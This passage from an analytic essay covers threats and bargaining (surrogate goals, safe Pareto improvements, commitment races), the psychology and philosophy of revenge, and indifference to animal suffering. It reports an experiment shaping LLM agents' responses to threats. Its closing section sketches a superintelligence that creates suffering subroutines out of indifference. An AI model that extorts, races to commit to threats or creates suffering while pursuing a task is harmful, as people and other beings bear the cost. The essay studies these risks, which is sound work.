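Refusing everything that feels like a threat can also prevent legitimate bargains, because two states may honestly disagree about what is fair. Clifton mentions the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. If the second state thinks 50–50 is fair and the first demands 60, the second could agree with 65% probability and otherwise fight. The first would then expect 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 30 = 49.5, slightly less than the 50 it could have had by asking for half, so it gains nothing by being greedy. If the two honestly disagree, they still make a deal 65% of the time, but they fight the other 35%.

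### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make the threatened act harmless, on the assumption that agents will make threats and carry some of them out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named the approach "surrogate goals" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

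First, Bob picks something harmless that he doesn't care about, such as the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He then makes himself, or an AI agent that bargains for him, as determined to prevent the sphere as he is to protect his savings. Finally, he convinces Alice that he has done this. She can now threaten to make the sphere instead of destroying his savings. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the sphere is made and he keeps his savings.

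Suppose Bob pays 70% of the time, Alice always carries out her threat if he refuses, and the sphere would cost her $500, the same as the button. Bob's average loss is $3,700 under the old threat (0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $10,000) but only $700 under the new one, because the sphere does him no real harm. Alice's average gain is $550 either way, so she has no reason to object. Bob still loses money to extortion, and Alice may use that money to become more powerful.

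Baumann lists several conditions for this to work. The new goal must not distract Bob from his other aims, so he should pick something that almost never occurs. Alice must find it hard to threaten the new goal and his other aims at once. She must also believe that he cares about the sphere, but once he does, he has a reason to keep quiet about it. He would therefore do better to announce the change before he makes it.

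The new threat should also be about as attractive to Alice as the old one. If it is less attractive, she may go on threatening his savings, or punish him for changing his goals. If it is more attractive, he invites more extortion. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that Bob may not know what carrying out each threat would cost her. Suppose making the sphere would cost some extortionists $400 and others $700. The second group will stick to the old threat unless Bob becomes willing to pay more to prevent spheres, but that would make extortion more profitable for the first group.

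A sadistic extortionist is harder to deflect, since he wants Bob to suffer as well as to pay. A sphere is a poor substitute for that suffering, just as an actor's screams are. Surrogate goals therefore work best against threats from people with purely instrumental motives.

Baumann also discusses the objection that once Bob cares about spheres, he would have reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to remove his concern for them. Baumann thinks Bob could prevent this by committing not to change his goals again, but isn't sure how Bob would do that.

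Humans can't easily choose to care about platinum spheres, but developers can try to give AI agents such a goal. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version, it threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him if he refuses. In the other, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

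Instructing the models to treat the two threats alike worked poorly. Further training on examples of the desired responses came much closer, as did a method that used three separate requests. In that method, the model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues separated these steps partly because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. A rational Bob is also tempted to resist a threat he knows is harmless, and if Alice expects him to resist, she will threaten his savings instead.

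The method with three requests also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. But the experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. It had no real threatener, so it didn't test whether an extortionist would believe in the new goal and switch to the harmless threat.

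### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Such an improvement makes nobody worse off, and somebody better off in at least some outcomes, no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved. It is useful when the parties can't agree on a compromise because each expects to win without one.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player chooses to dare or to swerve. If only one player dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 3. But if each player expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring, so neither will agree to the toss.

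Each player could instead write “dare” or “swerve” on a piece of paper, after both have bound themselves to actions and payments that depend on the two answers. The agreement changes their payoffs as follows, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| Choices | Original game | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
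| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because every payoff changes by the same rule, each player's best choice stays the same. Each player should therefore write down what he would have done anyway, and neither can end up worse off. If both write "dare", they now crash 5 times in 12 instead of every time. The extra value elsewhere in the table comes from an option that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose it unless the first had promised to share the 8.

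When the game has no such option, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. If both players write “dare”, they avoid the crash but pay the outsider everything they saved, so each still ends up with −9. The outsider pays the players in advance for this contract, and they keep that money whatever happens. The players fear a clash as much as before, but if one happens, they pay the outsider instead of crashing.

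Such improvements require binding commitments and a shared expectation that people will play the new game like the old one. The parties must also agree on which improvement to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments greatly increased the number of games they could improve, but tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement. Random games may be a poor guide to how often real conflicts could benefit.

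### The strategist's reply

A strategist can accept all of this and still expect rational agents to invest heavily in the power to hurt. In Fearon's example, suppose the first state develops a weapon that raises its opponent's losses from fighting from 20 to 50. The opponent now expects no net gain from a war, so it might accept a single unit of the 100. The first state can gain 30 more units than before without firing the weapon, as long as its opponent believes it would. Fines and treaties may also depend on a credible threat, because a raider has to expect something worse if he doesn't pay his fine.

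Living under such threats is unpleasant, and some threats will be carried out by mistake. If better bargaining reduces the share of threats carried out from one in ten to one in a hundred, but each one carried out causes a hundred times as much suffering, the expected total suffering rises tenfold.

Two states can also make incompatible commitments. Suppose each considers vowing to fight unless it gets 60 of the 100 units, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will settle for 40. If war is worth 30 units to each, the vow has an expected value of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54, which is better than an even split. But if both make the vow, their demands total 120 units and they must fight. Each may also hurry to commit first, because once one side has visibly committed, the other can only choose between 40 units and war. Hurrying leaves both less time to find out what the other has already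 vowed.

Clifton thinks that being able to prove one's commitments does not solve this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. He suggests adding a fallback to each commitment, such as a promise to try another round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe computer programs with a similar fallback. When their usual strategies would lead to a wasteful clash, the programs replace it with an outcome that is better for both sides. This works only if both sides have adopted such programs, and an agent that rushed to commit without a fallback may be unable to add one later.

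## Whether the wish for retribution would survive

Someone who wants revenge will want to carry out his threats, so they are believable without the timer or forfeit that a calculating person would need. This makes it harder to predict whether greater rationality would remove the wish for retribution than whether it would remove the other motives. An avenger wants the wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake, but people may have this desire only because it frightened off their ancestors' enemies. A more rational avenger could therefore see the desire as a mistake or as an asset worth keeping.

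### A thief and a vengeful victim

Suppose a thief can take goods worth 10 from a victim. The victim could then hunt him down, but the victim would lose another 4 and the thief would lose 15. A victim who considers only what he can still gain or lose won't take revenge, because it would raise his losses from 10 to 14. The thief can foresee this, so he robs the victim. But if the thief knows the victim is vengeful, he expects to gain 10 and lose 15, so he stays away.

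| Victim | What the thief does | Victim's result | Thief's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Robs him and gets away with it | −10 | +10 |
| Vengeful, and the thief knows it | Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Vengeful, but the thief thinks he is calculating | Robs him and pays for it | −14 | −5 |

A vengeful man loses nothing if the thief recognises that he is vengeful. If the thief doesn't, he loses 14, the 10 stolen plus 4 from taking revenge. If thieves recognise vengefulness with probability *p*, he loses 14(1 − *p*) on average. A calculating man loses 10 either way, so the vengeful man does better if *p* is above 4/14, or about 29%. The threshold rises if he loses more by taking revenge. If the thief is vengeful too, and strikes back so that the victim loses another 8, *p* must be above 12/22, or about 55%.

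The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that anger and other emotions help people by committing them to acts that a calculating person would not carry out. In *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) apply a similar idea to nuclear war. They ask why everyone is so sure that a country would retaliate after a nuclear attack, when retaliating might gain it nothing. They answer that humans share a thirst for retaliation, which evolved because it deterred attackers. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, so the tendency may be older than our species.

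Some experimental evidence suggests that a vengeful reputation is useful. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people and animals punish, describes a game in which players could punish partners who had refused to help them. Players tended to spend more on punishment when future partners would hear about it, and people were more likely to help a partner known for punishing.

A desire for revenge can't deter anyone who is unaware of it. *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, examines this condition using a model in which randomly matched pairs play a game. What the players want determines how they act, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If players can see each other's preferences, wanting something other than material success can raise a player's material payoff, because others respond to it. This advantage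 disappears when preferences are hidden, and any stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that neither player could get a higher material payoff by changing only his own behaviour.

Suppose thieves can't tell who is vengeful but know what share of people are. If that share is below two thirds, robbery is profitable, so they rob everyone, and vengeful people do worse than others because they lose 14 instead of 10. If the share is above two thirds, thieves leave everyone alone, and calculating people are just as safe as the vengeful people who protect them. They also lose 4 less whenever a reckless thief robs them anyway. Vengefulness may then protect the whole population, but no individual gains by being vengeful.

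Dekel and his co-authors drew both players from the same population. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends their approach to games in which the players have different roles, such as thief and victim. Both models treat the chance of seeing another player's preferences as fixed, but real people can fake a temper. If enough calculating victims do so, thieves will stop believing displays of anger, and people who really are vengeful will lose their protection too.

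Revenge is also risky because the other side may not accept it as justified. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, players who shared the benefits of a common fund could pay to punish one another over several rounds. The experimenters counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the other retaliated, and the first punished again. The 71 vendettas lasted almost four rounds on average, and 46% stopped only because the final round had arrived. A vendetta followed in 23% of cases when a player who had contributed to the fund punished one who had not, compared with about half of cases for other punishments.

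### When a threat has failed

A calculating person might try to get the same protection by announcing that he will hunt down anyone who robs him. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be rational for him to carry out the threat if someone robs him anyway.

Gregory Kavka discussed such cases in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) and later invented a puzzle about a similar problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you in the morning if you had the intention, whether or not you then drink. Kavka thought a rational person would find it very hard to win the prize, because you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

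The same reasoning applies to the victim. He would benefit from intending to take revenge, but he knows that he would have no reason to do it after a robbery, so he can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that people in such situations may have reason to change their character. On this view, the victim would have to become someone who would take revenge.

David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He thought a rational person should assess the whole plan, including the chance that the threat will fail. If nine out of ten thieves would believe the threat, the victim expects to lose 1.4 per thief with the plan and 10 without it. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt such a plan, it is also rational to carry it out when the threat fails. Someone who always reconsiders afterwards can't adopt the plan, so they lose 10 every time.

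Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. A farmer who has received help with his harvest, after promising to help his neighbour in return, should keep his promise because he is still better off than if they had never made the arrangement. The robbery victim's revenge fails this test, because he loses 14 if he takes it and would have lost only 10 if he had never made a threat.

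The result may be different if the victim expects many thieves. A shopkeeper whose threat deters nine thieves but not the tenth loses 14 in total, compared with 100 if he had never made threats. If he assesses his policy as a whole, he passes Gauthier's later test even though he takes revenge on the tenth thief. A person who faces only one thief in his life has no such benefit to offset his loss.

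Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but denied that this makes the later acts rational. In his example, a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but what Parfit does under its influence is still irrational.

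If Gauthier's original view is correct, an agent that others know to be rational could deter thieves just by deciding to retaliate, without wanting anyone to suffer. On Parfit's view, which treats revenge as irrational, a rational agent would need either a desire for revenge or some device that retaliates on its behalf. Parfit's view therefore gives a rational agent more reason to remain vengeful. This matters most for agents whose motives others can see but who have no other way to commit themselves to retaliating.

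### Dropping, keeping or replacing the motive

An agent that cares only about its property has good reason to replace vengefulness with a deliberate policy of punishment, if it can make the policy believable. A policy lets it choose how severely to punish. In the original example, the thief is deterred if he expects to lose even slightly more than the 10 he gains. Suppose a milder retaliation makes him lose 11 and reduces the victim's own loss from retaliating proportionately, from 4 to about 2.9. The milder policy still deters any thief who knows about it, and it leaves the victim better off once 23% of thieves know about it, instead of 29%. The victim could also exempt thieves who were insane, or abandon the policy if it started a feud.

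A vengeful person is less likely to make such adjustments. Macé and colleagues note that people sometimes take disproportionate revenge, and suggest that a tendency that evolved for deterrence may have spread to cases where it no longer serves that purpose. They also describe how excessive punishments could survive. If a threat is so frightening that everyone obeys, nobody has to carry it out, so nobody suffers the consequences of its severity. The excess becomes a problem only when somebody disobeys, perhaps by accident.

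In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton question whether an agent needs a special desire, such as a desire for revenge. Models of evolving preferences usually assume that agents play a Nash equilibrium given what they want. If agents can use other strategies, one that follows a rule of retaliating could deter thieves as well as one that wants revenge. But a separate rule for every situation is complicated, and a single desire can guide an agent in many situations. They argue that preferences about how others fare can be evolutionarily stable when this complexity is penalized. A more intelligent agent could presumably handle more complicated rules, so it would need the desire less.

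None of this gives someone who wants retribution for its own sake a reason to give it up. If a man's final aim is that murderers get what they deserve, he will refuse a drug that would make him forgiving, just as the ideally coherent Caligula refuses to become kind. He may also still punish when doing so would deter nobody, for instance when the offender is dying and nobody else will hear about it.

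A retributive person wants people to suffer only if they have done wrong. He could be content in a town with no crime, where a sadist would still look for victims, and he has no reason to encourage murders so that he can punish them. If more capable agents became very good at preventing wrongdoing, they might remain as retributive as people are now but seldom punish anyone.

### What people want when they punish

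If people wanted revenge only as a deterrent, they should care most about whether punishing an offender would prevent further offences. Experiments on sentencing suggest that they don't. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, asked people to choose punishments for various wrongs. In their first study, the 336 participants gave much weight to how serious and immoral the offence was, but little to how often people committed such offences or how likely the authorities were to detect them. Both should matter to someone trying to deter crime, since an offence that is harder to detect needs a harsher penalty to produce the same expected punishment.

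*Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) tested whether people punish to keep dangerous offenders off the streets. The study varied the seriousness of the offence and the likelihood that the offender would do something similar again. Participants gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the risk of another offence made no difference.

The reasons people give for punishing differ from the ones they seem to act on. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two nationally representative studies in which people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Carlsmith had earlier studied which facts people consider when they sentence an offender. In that work, according to the British Psychological Society, students who received information relevant to retribution tended to be more confident in their sentences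 than those who received other information. Carlsmith told Science News, in *Why people punish*, that people “don’t seem to know why they punish”.

Participants in these studies spent no money and harmed no real offender. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) used real money. Two players could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third, the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the amount entrusted. The trustee then returned nothing, a quarter or half of one player's money, while a computer decided how much the other player got back. One of the two players could then spend up to 5 more francs to punish the trustee, who lost twice the amount spent.

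In half of the games, the trustee would receive a message saying whether the player had punished him. In the others, he would never find out, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much money he had started with. The player had to pass a quiz to show that he understood this. Hidden punishment can't teach the trustee a lesson, so Crockett and colleagues treated it as a measure of retribution.

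The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 games with different partners. They punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share, even when the punishment was hidden. To rule out spite and a dislike of unequal payoffs as explanations, Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer decided what the trustee returned. The men spent less on hidden punishment when the computer caused the unfair result than when the trustee did. They also punished trustees who had cheated somebody else, though less severely than those who had cheated them.

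Deterrence mattered too, because the men punished more often and spent more when the trustee would find out. Afterwards, they rated how much each motive had influenced them on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.06 for deterrence and 1.75 for retribution. Men who rated deterrence higher tended to spend more on open punishment than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42). But the men's ratings for retribution were almost unrelated to how much hidden punishment they imposed (a correlation of 0.02).

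This is good evidence that people will pay to punish without any prospect of deterring the offender, but it doesn't show why. *Does suffering suffice?*, a paper on retributive attitudes, suggests that people may punish in secret out of a habit formed in ordinary life, where they have a reputation to protect. A study of third-party punishment by Krasnow and colleagues (2016) also points to self-interest. When people didn't know how an offender would treat them, they inferred it from how he had treated others, and this inference predicted whether they punished him. When they did know, his treatment of them mattered more than his treatment of others. A desire for justice could have evolved from self-defence and still feel impartial.

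The men in Crockett's experiment may also not have wanted anyone to suffer. A trustee who didn't know he had lost money was poorer but had no reason to feel bad. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It’s Not about the Money. It’s about Sending a Message!*, tried to distinguish between wanting an offender to have less, wanting him to feel bad, and wanting him to understand why.

The researchers paired people online to share a task of adjusting 50 sliders for the same fixed pay. One person, the allocator, decided how to divide the work. Unknown to the other person, the allocator could assign them only 40 or 45 sliders, so every recipient faced an unfair decision. Each recipient then learned that both people would get a surprise bonus of $1. At no cost to themselves, recipients could leave the allocator's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents. Only the 50-cent cut came with a message,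 and its content depended on which of four groups the recipient was in.

| Message sent with the 50-cent cut | Recipients who chose that cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| Your bonus has been reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
| The same reason, adding that your partner decided on the cut | 34% |

When the allocator was told about the loss but not the reason for the cut, the share of people choosing the milder cut rose only from 20% to 26%, which could easily have been chance. Giving the reason doubled the share. The share choosing the 90-cent cut fell from 43% with no message to about 25% with the reason, so most of the additional people who chose the milder cut would otherwise have punished more harshly. Molnar and colleagues conclude that people want offenders to understand why they are being punished, and found very little evidence of a wish merely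 to make them suffer. They also report that deterrence does not explain the preference.

The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge is generally unlikely to satisfy the avenger. In several experiments, he found that victims were most satisfied when offenders showed that they understood why the victims had taken revenge.

An avenger who wants to be understood might accept a substitute that involves less suffering, such as a sincere admission of guilt, which would make retribution much less dangerous than it seems. But Molnar and colleagues had earlier asked 194 people to imagine a similar unfair division of work, and let them combine any message with any cut to the other person's bonus, or with none. Of these, 87% chose a cut, and only three people chose to give the reason without cutting the bonus. An explanation alone therefore seems to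 satisfy few people, although the other person had no chance to admit guilt. A bereaved parent may also want more from a murderer than these participants wanted from a stranger who gave them too much work.

Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), in *Revenge*, the review that Buhler quotes, conclude that deterrence may be among the least influential of the immediate causes of revenge, partly because vengeful people often feel less safe from future harm than others do. That would be strange if they took revenge to feel protected. But danger might also make people vengeful, so this evidence is fairly weak. The reviewers also mention a finding more consistent with deterrence, that people feel better about revenge when it has changed the offender for the better. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* points out that if people wanted only retribution, punishment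 should satisfy them equally whatever effect it had on the offender.

### Whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer

Retributivists think there is a real reason to punish wrongdoers, whatever the origin of the wish to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* contrasts their view with consequentialist accounts, which justify punishment by its good effects, and with hybrids of the two. If retributivists are right, greater rationality might strengthen the wish to punish.

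Immanuel Kant gave the best-known statement of the view in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He held that a court must never punish a criminal merely as a means to some other good, because that would treat a person as a thing. It may punish him only because he has committed a crime, and in proportion to it. Kant thought that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter around the world, they should first execute the last murderer in prison, even though no society would remain to protect.

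The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends retributivism by asking which general principle best explains our judgements about particular cases. Many people who read about a brutal murderer think he should suffer even if he will never offend again and nobody would learn of his punishment. Moore admits that such judgements may come from resentment or a taste for cruelty, which are poor guides to morality. He therefore asks readers to imagine that they committed the murder themselves. He thinks they would feel intensely guilty and believe they deserved punishment. Guilt seems a more respectable source for such judgements than anger, and nobody enjoys feeling guilty.

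In *For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything* (2004), Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued against the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. They imagined scientists who choose a man's genes and control his upbringing to turn him into a criminal. He commits a murder, and his mind works as well as anyone else's. It seems unfair to say that he deserves to suffer, since forces beyond his control made him what he is. But nobody chooses their own genes or childhood, so Greene and Cohen conclude that it is unfair to say this of anyone. They expected neuroscience to make this more obvious, and people to care less about retribution and more about the effects of punishment.

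In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene added that people punish because they are angry, and that anger evolved because punishing offenders was useful. He argued that philosophers then construct theories to justify what they already feel. On his account, we would feel that murderers deserve to suffer whether or not they did, so the feeling is no evidence that they do. The experiments support part of his view, because people choose punishments that reflect how outrageous the offence was but explain them as deterrence.

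Moore and other compatibilists reply that a person can be responsible for an act even though earlier events caused it. On their view, he is responsible if he understood what he was doing and acted for his own reasons. A compatibilist can say that the scientists' murderer is responsible if his mind really is normal, and that the scientists are guilty too. Someone who accepts this could learn everything about how brains produce decisions and still think that murderers deserve to suffer.

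Ordinary people's views seem to depend on how the question is asked. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. Asked in general terms, most participants said nobody there could be fully responsible for his actions. When others read about a particular man in that universe who burned his wife and children to death, most said he was fully responsible. Retributivists can argue that the details help people see what he deserves, though critics can reply that they make people too angry to think clearly.

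Another reply is that evolution also explains why parents love their children and why people dislike pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits retributive feelings, it may also discredit the concern about suffering that leads Greene to prefer consequentialism. A debunker can answer that anyone in agony has direct evidence that agony is bad, whereas nobody has a comparable experience of another person deserving it. The guilt Moore appeals to may seem to be such an experience, but it could have evolved because remorseful people found it easier to win back their friends.

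Greene's argument, if it works, removes a reason to believe in desert without proving that nobody deserves to suffer. How much this would change someone's wish for retribution depends on why he wants the other person to suffer. A judge who wants a murderer to suffer only because he thinks the murderer deserves it would lose that motive if he stopped believing in desert. A man who hates the thief who ruined him could stop believing in desert and still hate the thief, but his motive for wanting the thief to suffer would then be spite.

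The belief that people should suffer only what they deserve also limits how much suffering a retributivist wants. Kant's principle forbids punishing the innocent, even to frighten others, and forbids torturing one thief in a hundred as a deterrent because catching more would be expensive. A retributive ruler who accepted it could cause less suffering than one interested only in deterrence. But the limit depends on what he thinks people deserve. Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment, and someone who thought that was just would not think the punishment should ever stop.

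## Whether indifference to suffering would survive

An egg producer who gives the suffering of hens no weight keeps them in cages because cages produce the cheapest eggs. She is right about that, and her aims don't conflict, so better means-end reasoning would help her run the business but wouldn't lead her to take the hens out of their cages. A judge who wants the guilty to suffer may find out that he has convicted the wrong man, but she can't make any comparable discovery.

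An egg farmer who is indifferent to her hens' suffering considers their pain only when it affects output. Suppose a treatment for sore feet costs 10 cents per hen. She buys it if treated hens lay 12 cents' worth of extra eggs, but not if they lay only 8 cents' worth, however much their feet hurt.

### Not caring, not knowing and not wanting to know

Better information can change people who cause suffering only because they don't know about it. *Chilean public attitudes towards beef production systems* includes comments from people who neither approved nor disapproved of a way of raising cattle. Some wrote that they liked meat and didn't care how farmers produced it. But 47 said they didn't know enough about the subject, and one of them added that this wasn't the same as being indifferent.

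People who avoid the information are harder to classify. Someone who switches off a film about a slaughterhouse probably minds the animals' pain, because someone who gave it no weight at all could keep watching. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* describes research in which vegetarians and people who ate meat less than three times a week were less willing to ignore bad news about farming than other consumers, who preferred to stay "strategically ignorant".

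Some shoppers are uninformed about animal welfare but aren't avoiding the facts. *Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices* points out that understanding welfare information takes time and effort, and that shoppers lose little by choosing badly. A shopper who doesn't care will skip the label because reading it is a nuisance, but he won't object if a friend reads it aloud. Someone who is avoiding the facts might ask the friend to stop.

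Epistemic rationality makes it somewhat harder for people to avoid the facts. A man who won't look inside a barn because he expects to be upset already has evidence about what is in it, so he can't reasonably believe that the animals are fine. But his refusal to look may still be means-end rational if seeing the animals would spoil his dinner or lead him to pay more for it, and he wants neither.

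### How price decides

Suppose a harmful method of producing something costs 100 and a harmless one costs 105. An agent will choose the harmless method only if it values avoiding the suffering at more than 5. The table shows what three agents would do as the harmless method gets cheaper.

| Price of the harmless method | No concern | Concern worth 3 | Concern worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless |
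| 102 | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| 100 | Either | Harmless | Harmless |
| 98 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

At 105, the agent whose concern is worth 3 behaves exactly like the agent with no concern, so its mild sympathy does not help the victims.

Intelligence can close the cost gap by making the harmless method cheaper, but it can also make the harmful one cheaper. Farmers once had to let chickens outside because the birds needed sunlight to make vitamin D. When manufacturers learned to add the vitamin to feed, farmers could keep chickens indoors for life. If the cost of the harmful method in the example falls to 80 and that of the harmless one to 92, the gap grows from 5 to 12. Even the agent who would pay 10 more to avoid causing suffering then goes back to the harmful method, although the harmless one is cheaper than before.

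Progress can also increase total production. Suppose 10% of buyers will pay a premium of 5 to avoid causing harm, and 30% will pay a premium of 2. When the premium falls from 5 to 2, the harmful share of sales falls from 90% to 70%. But if sales also double from 100 units to 200, the number of harmful units rises from 90 to 140.

Most people seem to care about farm animals, but not much. According to *Consumers’ Concerns and Perceptions of Farm Animal Welfare*, only 3% of Europeans are willing to pay over 20% more for products from better-treated animals, and 35% would pay nothing extra.

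Real buyers don't respond only to the gap between two prices. Salvi, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Carrot, stick, or both?*, tested three pricing schemes at a Swiss university to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They made vegetarian meals 2.50 francs cheaper, made meat and fish meals 2.50 francs more expensive, or made both changes at 1.20 francs each. The gap changed by almost the same amount each time, but the vegetarian share of meals, normally 41%, was about 42% with the discount, 48% with the combined scheme and 52% with the surcharge. The surcharge's effect may partly have come from meat eaters going elsewhere, because sales fell by 12% in the cafeterias that imposed it.

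### Factory farming

Factory farmers crowd animals together because it makes meat and eggs cheap, and most of them would presumably accept a painless substitute that earned as much. People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%.

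Nobody knows exactly how many of these animals lived on factory farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, and 99% of farmed animals in the United States, are factory-farmed. Including farmed fish raises the global share to 94%, but estimates of the number of farmed fish range from 39 billion to 216 billion.

Meat production is shifting towards smaller animals. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Pigs and poultry driving global meat production* (2026) cites FAO figures that world meat production grew by 2.5% in 2025, and poultry production by 3.7%. A tonne of chicken takes many more animals than a tonne of beef, so the number of animals can grow faster than the amount of meat.

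If ignorance explained most of this indifference, people who learned about factory farms should buy less meat. People who know more about animal welfare seem to care more about it. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern* reports that in the European Union, knowledge of animal welfare is a better predictor of how important people think it is than social or demographic factors are. But this may be because people who already care learn more.

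Information also affects what people say they will do. *Consumers’ Attitudes towards Animal Suffering* describes a study in which 590 Germans read articles about the harm that eating meat does to animals. Afterwards, 150 believed they would eat less meat. According to the same review, such information can instead prompt people to justify eating meat.

Their behaviour changes much less. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. All of them measured what people ate, rather than what they intended to eat, at least a day after the intervention began. On average, the interventions reduced consumption by 0.07 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's daily intake were 60 grams, that would be about 4 grams a day. Appeals to animal welfare reduced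 consumption by only 0.03 standard deviations, or about 2 grams a day. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average for all interventions was 0.01, which could easily have been chance.

Campaigns against red and processed meat had a larger average effect, 0.25. But those studies didn't measure whether people ate more chicken or fish instead. Green and colleagues think this switch is likely and might be worse for animals.

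These results are what one would expect if most people cared, but not enough to make the sacrifice involved. They don't prove that people are indifferent. Some participants may have known the facts already, and a leaflet may be too weak to make anyone picture life in a cage. Others may have cared but thought that one person's shopping makes no difference to any farm.

People changed more when researchers also made it easier to eat less meat. In *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, a trial with 115 regular meat eaters, half the participants received free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes and information about the benefits of eating less meat. After the four weeks, they were eating 63 grams less meat a day than the control group, from a starting point of about 130 grams. Four weeks after the free food stopped, the difference was 39 grams. The trial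 can't show how much of the reduction was due to price, since participants received the food, recipes and information together.

### Suffering as a by-product of advanced systems

New technology could create new kinds of victims. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) imagine a superintelligence that builds robots or programs to work for it. Pain evolved in animals because it guides their behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might be the simplest way to guide behaviour. If workers that could feel pain, called suffering subroutines, were the most efficient kind, a superintelligence that didn't care about suffering would have a reason to build them, and their pain wouldn't deter it.

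Such workers might have few pleasures to make up for their pain, because a superintelligence that wanted them to be obedient might find fear useful but not joy. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play that gradually builds skills and friendships.

Evolution produced pain, but that is weak evidence about what an engineer would choose, because evolution had to modify existing nervous systems and an engineer can start again. A smoke alarm detects danger without feeling anything. Workers that have to learn and improvise may need a more complicated signal, but nobody knows whether it would have to hurt. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that it is unresolved what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent system is more likely to create large numbers of suffering programs by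 accident.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the outcome could depend on how hard it is to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. This kind of s-risk is unlikely if designing them is very easy, but if it takes effort, some agents may not have enough reason to make that effort.

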